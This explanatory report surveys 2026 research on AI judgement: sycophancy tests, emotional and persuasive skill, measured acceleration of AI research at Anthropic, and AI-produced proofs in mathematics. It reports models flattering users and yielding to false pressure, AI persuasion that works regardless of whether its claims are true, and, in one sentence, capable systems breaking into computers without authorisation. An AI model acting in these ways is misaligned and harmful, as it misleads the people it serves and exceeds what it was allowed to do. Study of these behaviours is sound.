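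Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between people with opposing leanings shrank by about 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would grow.

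The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a more candid one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI. An ordinary chatbot can still help because it mentions considerations the user had overlooked, and on tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to it. This benefit largely disappeared when Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more sycophantic, so flattery harmed people's judgement in both studies.

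The type of decision probably matters as well. Choosing between shares and bonds doesn't require someone to admit hurting a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and the others, but sharing money with an anonymous stranger is very different from a quarrel with a sister.

They also give a reason to doubt that the market will keep making AI more sycophantic. Their participants rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People may like flattery only up to a point, and current models may already supply about as much as they want.

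### Whether better models are less sycophantic

Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. This was early evidence against the idea that wisdom comes with capability, because wiser models should give in to users less.

Later comparisons show no steady trend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three generations of Google's Gemini models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so the third was about as sycophantic as the first. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure in 18% of cases, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1, though six models were too few to establish a general pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann tested another 54 models from eight companies and saw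 no clear change over time.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of current models. A simulated user has five exchanges with a model, repeating requests, appealing to personal experience or gently pushing back. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. Another AI then judges separately whether the model kept to the evidence and whether it responded properly to the user's feelings.

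Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept scenarios that one of the models had already failed. In 94% of the failures, the model went wrong after its first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed them. This is another reason not to infer from one wise answer that a model will act wisely.

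In some failures, the model also helped with something inconsistent with what it had written. Under the scoring rules, a model fails if it acknowledges that nobody has proved a colleague missed a deadline on purpose but still drafts a demand for his dismissal.

Instructions made a large difference to how often the models failed. The table shows failure rates for two of them under ordinary instructions, instructions to put accuracy first, and instructions to be both accurate and warm.

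| Model and type of failure | Ordinary | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, mishandling feelings | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, mishandling feelings | 5.5% | 41.8% | under 2% |

Telling the models to be accurate stopped most of the sycophancy but made them colder. The third set of instructions avoided most of this trade-off, though the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. The models evidently have much of the ability to be both firm and kind, but don't reliably use it unless instructed to. This fits the view that developers have to work on good judgement separately, and also suggests that doing so may not be very difficult.

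A low sycophancy score can mean that a model is stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for the company's Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Opus 5 barely distinguished between good and bad reasons to change its mind, and Sonnet 5 did so only a little better. In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, by contrast, no model ever refused to change its position when the user produced good new evidence. Models may be better at recognizing direct proof than at deciding how far to trust a source. The second skill is closer to the kind of judgement that Johnson and colleagues think AI lacks.

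### Reading people

Relational skill includes at least three abilities: working out what people feel and why, comforting them or changing their minds, and being in a relationship in which each side owes the other something. Experiments have tested the first two far more than the third.

In 2025, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six AI models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. A typical question describes someone whose colleague has stolen his idea and is being praised for it, and asks for the most effective reaction. The models chose the best answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as difficult as the originals for the 467 people who took both.

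These were not the strongest models of their time, so AI is probably well above the human average on such tests by now. But the tests give the model a short, clear description with all the relevant facts, which people seldom get in real conversations. When a friend says she is fine, the listener has to notice her tone, remember what happened last month and decide whether to ask. The sycophancy experiments also show that a model may identify the best reaction in a test but not choose it when an angry user wants to hear something else.

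### Comforting people

Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht compared GPT-4's and people's written replies to accounts of good and bad experiences. In four experiments published in 2025, 556 participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than those of people, including trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. However, the participants were third parties, not the people who had written the accounts.

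In the same year, Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those who believed this found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference was greatest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Many participants also preferred waiting for a human reply to getting an AI reply immediately.

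These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Ovsyannikova's compared different texts, and participants preferred the AI replies even when they were labelled, while Rubin's kept the text the same and changed only the label. AI can write better comforting words than most people do and still lose part of the benefit because the reader knows where they came from. A letter from a friend shows that the friend spent time on it. Better writing can't show that, so greater intelligence might not restore the lost benefit, although people's attitudes to AI may change.

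### Changing people's minds

The strongest evidence that AI already surpasses expert humans at a relational skill comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

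The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The table shows how much each group shifted opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
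| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters studied their own transcripts, practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

The AI's advantage came mainly from its speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and this number predicted persuasion well for both people and AI. This looks more like what Bostrom calls weak superintelligence, roughly human ability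 running faster, than like a deeper understanding of people. Matching world-class debaters would still be remarkable for a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

Persuasion also depended little on truth. The total number of claims a partner made predicted changes of opinion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when the claims were false. An AI could therefore become superhuman at persuading people while giving them worse beliefs.

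The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the conversations took place by text between strangers, so the AI's lead might be smaller against a doctor or friend whom the listener already trusts.

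### Relationships over weeks and months

A relationship with duties on both sides takes time to develop, so trials of long-term chatbot use come closest to testing one. Michael Heinz and colleagues reported one of the most encouraging in 2025. They gave 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for therapy, or a place on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average in those who used Therabot, a significantly larger improvement than in those on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. However, staff supervised the conversations. The trial also had no group treated by human therapists, so it can't show whether Therabot or a human therapist works better.

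General-purpose chatbots have done less well. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

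In trials from 2025 with about 3,500 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. This pattern is more typical of habits that people find hard to give up than of good friendships.

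These trials all measured effects on the user, and none tested the AI's own conduct, such as whether it would keep a secret when a third person asked about it, or remember and keep a promise after two months when breaking it would be more convenient. Researchers could test this in any system with a lasting memory. It would be harder to decide whether the AI owed the user anything, because the company that runs it can change or withdraw it at any time. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The model controlled neither decision, so even a chatbot that behaved perfectly could not have guaranteed that it would remain available.

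## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

The best estimate so far, from November 2026, is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that the process could keep accelerating by itself. Most of the other evidence comes from AI companies' own reports, and much of it measures how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes.

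### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reported that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

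Some of that code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. A more reliable service may help customers, but it does little to improve the next model.

In September the company introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures research as well as code, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in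 building AI surging?* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic estimated these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. It used its own models to do the rating, so Claude partly rated its own importance. The index is also a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up the work. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the real gain could be larger, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

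OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

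*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking laboratories' spending, because a laboratory where AI is replacing researchers should spend relatively more on computers and less on salaries. One clue of this kind, noted by Cunningham and colleagues, is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently found them worth paying for, but it did not give the starting share, which may have been tiny.

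### Tasks with a fixed goal and tasks without one

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

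Anthropic warns against expecting real training runs to speed up by that much, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows a very large improvement in one year. But Cunningham and colleagues would expect AI to do best on tasks like this one, which is about as easy to verify as a task can be because timing the code measures the result.

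Claude has also improved at engineering problems that are less clearly defined. On the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's staff gave it, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In one case, when a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to an obscure setting. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days.

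Agents did less well in an outside test of complete research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still, the test shows how an AI could do nearly all the labour in a research project without producing anything the field wants.

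### How much faster people think they work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Such self-reports may be unreliable. In a 2025 experiment, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. In Becker's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

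By October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). This was twice what they had claimed with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

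Even accurate answers would not show that the company's research was moving 12 times faster. Researchers who write code much faster still share the same chips for their experiments, and someone has to check the code. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

### Whether the models are improving faster

If AI greatly speeds up research, new models should improve faster than before, which is easier to check from outside. Epoch AI's public data show little sign of this acceleration. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose fairly steadily between September 2024 and September 2026, by about 14 points a year. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on real tasks from the company's own research.

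A single model can give a very different impression of the pace of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos Preview, interprets the model's ECI score as six months of normal progress made in two. That would be a threefold acceleration, but an unusually good model can appear even when the overall trend has not sped up.

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other sources of error, they estimated that the acceleration was about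 2 times but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

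Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document it published with the model, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. These figures can be reconciled, because a company can be improving its models twice as fast as last year without AI having doubled its pace, if something else contributed a little. But METR reviewed the data behind the August report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according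 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

METR's result seems to conflict with the steady public trend mainly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. METR also compared Anthropic with its own past, while Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any company, and a company catching up with its rivals can improve faster than the frontier.

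METR gave two reasons its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. And because the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. The result is therefore mainly evidence for faster progress in fields such as programming.

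Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR takes no payment for such work, so its estimate deserves more trust than a company's account of itself. But the estimate covers only one company, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

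### Whether AI's help could keep progress accelerating

A doubling in pace from AI lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Suppose that AI doubles a laboratory's research effort once and then stops improving, while the laboratory's other research effort keeps tripling every year. Progress would be twice as fast at first, but researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. In a simple version of Jones's model, where progress is proportional to research effort and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further gains twice as hard, the pace would be only 20% above its old level a year later.

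Cunningham and colleagues estimate how quickly it would have to grow if human staff and computing power stayed fixed. They start with two figures:

- **The return to research is about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a doubling of effort has gone with a doubling of efficiency.
- **Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.** This comes from the relation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

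Doubling efficiency therefore produces a model that scores 4.5 points higher. For progress to keep its pace, that model has to double the research effort, so each point has to raise effort by about 15%. If each point raised it by more, progress would accelerate by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to keep that pace.

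To see whether AI is that useful yet, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's employees claimed, each point has raised their productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is well below the 15% threshold, which would require about a twelvefold gain over the 16 points, and the researchers think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

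The 9% figure could easily be too high. It is based on the assumption that research effort grows as much as people's output, but research also requires computing power. If labour makes up a third of research effort, making labour four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 59%, or 3% per point.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and AI has probably become more useful to researchers with each new model. If the first 10 of the 16 points made people only 1.5 times as productive, and the last 6 raised this to 4 times, each of the last 6 would have added about 16%. That is just above the threshold, even though the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the return is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

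The calculation also combines figures for two different models, taking the 16 points from Opus 4.8 and the fourfold gain from a survey about Mythos Preview. The mismatch would change the conclusion only if Mythos Preview was less than about 9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The later survey figures are closer to the 15% threshold. Anthropic's staff claimed to be about 6 times as productive with Mythos 5 and 12 times as productive with its successor. If the successor scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, this claimed doubling would put the return above 15%. But METR considered these informal answers very weak, and they too measure people's output instead of total research effort.

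The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because researchers disagree about how quickly algorithms have improved. The table shows how the threshold would change if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training, used by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
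| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

With the last estimate, the claimed 9% would already be enough, but that estimate fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency had also grown tenfold a year, the ECI should have risen by about 25 points a year. It has risen by about 14, which is closer to what a threefold gain in efficiency would produce.

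Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year because both staff and chips have grown at around that rate, but they leave out the recent surge in AI programmers. If effort is growing fivefold a year for the same threefold gain in efficiency, each ECI point would have to add about 22%.

The paper also provides inputs for a separate estimate, which compares the benefit of a better model with that of running more copies of the old one. Research from 2023 implies that one extra ECI point is as useful as 15 to 30% more copies. For one point to increase total research effort by 15%, a laboratory would then have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers, and no laboratory is likely to be near that yet. This estimate is rough, because the research behind it is old and combines results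 from different tasks and models, but it also suggests that AI's help was not yet enough.

Together, these calculations suggest the loop was probably below the threshold in mid-2026, though perhaps not far below it. METR's finding doesn't change this conclusion much, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the period METR studied.

### Computing power

Experiments already use most of a laboratory's research computing power, so a shortage of computing power could slow AI systems that do research, as well as human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into the final training of its models.

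In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They collected data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory should shift its mix toward computing power, by a lot if it can easily substitute one for the other and hardly at all if it needs both in fixed proportions.

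Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted experiments. In their basic model, labour and computing power were good substitutes, so a large AI workforce could keep making progress with a fixed stock of chips. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Labour and computing power then became strong complements, and a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. In their paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu describe these results as inconclusive.

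METR reported no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. However, its researchers said they were not confident in this conclusion, and they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The conclusion also concerns a company that keeps buying chips, so it does not cover what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. That could happen for political reasons, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

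### What people still do

Anthropic says its researchers are still better than Claude at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognizing when an approach is a dead end. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

An Anthropic experiment shows that AI agents may need little human help with research. In April 2026, the company asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had worked on the problem for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also worked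 less well on full-sized models, which the original task did not test.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments from real projects when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models everything up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the project turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

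This is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor decision. At another 127 moments, when the human's next step had been good, the models suggested a better one only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models may still be real, since Anthropic tested every model on the same 129 moments. But Mythos Preview seems more useful for correcting a researcher's poor decisions than for replacing a researcher who is making good ones.

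Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never acquired good judgement. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies. If people still had to do 5% of the work, research could go at most 20 times as fast, and that share might grow. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to decide which ones deserve the limited computing power.

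AI may take over those decisions too. Anthropic suggests that research judgement could be like explaining jokes, which models did badly for years and then learned to do. Good research judgement resembles wisdom in some respects, because it requires knowing the limits of one's evidence and abandoning a favourite idea when it fails. But it is much easier to train than wisdom about people's lives, because a laboratory can run thousands of experiments, and an experiment can show within days whether a suggestion was good.

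## Individual discoveries and failures of judgement by recent AI systems

In 2026 AI systems produced proofs for two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Computer checks support both proofs, but the institute has not accepted either. However, people chose the problems and, in at least one case, also supplied the central method. In the same year, some of the most capable systems broke into computers without authorisation.

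### What one case can show

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's recent contributions to research mathematics as an "existence proof". These contributions show that a machine can make a significant mathematical discovery, because a single success proves that something is possible.

A single success is weak evidence of how often AI succeeds, because companies announce their successes and seldom list their failures. It also doesn't show whose contribution mattered most. A model that finishes a proof may have depended on a person who picked a promising problem, or on a method that someone else spent ten years developing.

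The best-known early case is the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, in March 2016. The move looked like a mistake to many commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won that game, and professionals later took up ideas from its play. In the fourth game, Lee made a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely, and AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Move 37 showed that a program could find a strong idea that experts had overlooked, but not that its judgement was reliable. In Boden's terms the move was exploration, since the rules and the aim of the game stayed the same.

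### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they do. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

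The prize rules accept either a proof that a fluid with no outside force on it always flows smoothly, or an example of a flow that breaks down, possibly under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's proof is of the second kind, so it answers the prize question without settling whether a flow can break down with no outside force.

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Its staff gave different versions of each open problem, and some easier problems, to separate groups of agents running on an unreleased model. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents working on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, found a blow-up. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from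 each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof received this guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

The agents evidently did most of the detailed mathematics, but they built on earlier work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had worked out how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force, whereas the prize problem requires a smooth one. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's system relied heavily on their work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the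 heroes of the story.

A rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find a blow-up in the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced it 12 hours before OpenAI published its proofs. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have benefited from the pair's work with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before the pair released it, and points out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. But it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It recognises that the pair solved the Euler problem with a force first.

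A model that got from the published literature to a solution in four days would be far more original than one that had learned from drafts of a closely related proof. The Lean check can't show which happened, because it tests only whether the proof is valid. In November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that many people found the result credible but that it still had not been formally recognized. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

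### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all of them came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. People steered the model much less than in the Navier–Stokes project, so the release is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

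OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so if each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model made some progress on about 9% of them. The share it solved could be quite different, because some manuscripts report only partial progress and one group may cover several problems. The rate would also change with the choice of problems.

At least some of the results are important. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had proved the one related to the Riemann hypothesis would have earned an instant Fields Medal. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs. The others need human reviewers, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

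More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had signed an open letter warning that AI companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, and not to use breakthroughs as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI drew on this advice when it published its computing estimates and the number of problems it had tried, which is needed to estimate a success rate.

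### A test with a fixed budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Thomas Bloom's catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 652 as unsolved. Bloom picked 68 that he considered significant and difficult. He guessed that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at every problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and counted only proofs verified in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

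The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. The table covers all its attempts at the five problems it solved at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at most of the other problems without solving any. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. A company that reported only the cheapest success could truthfully claim to have settled an important open question for $47. Astra's successes were probably not mainly luck, since it solved two of the problems every time it tried, while repeated attempts at most of the others failed.

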